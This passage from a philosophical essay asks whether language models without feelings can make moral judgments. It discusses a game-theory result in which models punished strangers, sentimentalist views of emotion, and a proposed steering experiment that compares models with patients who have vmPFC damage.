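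The models' indifference to losing points also has an obvious explanation, since they had no use for them. But the result fits poorly with Nerantzi's comparison. A purely selfish player would never give up points to punish a stranger in a one-off anonymous game, and these models did so more readily than people. They look more like overly strict enforcers of rules than psychopaths. They were older models, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

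### What the three claims imply for a language model

If emotion is part of moral judgment, a model that feels nothing never makes a moral judgment, however good its answers are. On this view, when it calls a theft wrong, it only reports what people call wrong. Some internalists say the same about psychopaths, but the case is stronger for the model because psychopaths have at least weak emotions. But some sentimentalists might define emotions by what they do rather than how they feel. If emotions in this functional sense help make up the model's verdicts, these sentimentalists would have to accept that a machine without feelings can make moral judgments.

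The causal claim is about how *people* reach their verdicts, so a model's answers can't refute it, just as a calculator's correct sums don't show how children add. But if the claim is true of people, a model that learned from their reactions might make more mistakes about wrongs nobody has reacted to yet. Suppose an employer trains a chatbot on a dead woman's messages so that her team can keep asking her questions. Someone might feel uneasy before knowing why, and the unease might make them think of the woman's family. A model would have to think of the family by drawing on similar cases, perhaps with help from its functional emotions.

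Researchers could test this with steering, which would alter a model much more precisely than a stroke or a tumour alters a brain. They could weaken the model's patterns for compassion and guilt, then ask it about sacrificial dilemmas and failed murders. If its verdicts moved in the same direction as those of patients with vmPFC damage, its functional emotions would probably be playing a role similar to the one the patients' emotions played before the damage. As a control, researchers could weaken unrelated patterns to check that the verdicts hadn't moved simply because the model was disturbed.

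A competent model without feelings would show that not every learner needs emotions of its own to develop moral judgment, but it wouldn't show that a child could do without them. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child has to learn from a few thousand quarrels and scoldings. Being upset may help her notice which ones matter.

It also wouldn't show that morality could exist without any emotion, because the people who wrote the training text had feelings. Removing every emotional word from the text wouldn't solve this, since the writers' emotions may also have influenced which acts they condemned. Researchers would need a model that had learned only from people who had never felt anything, and no such people exist.
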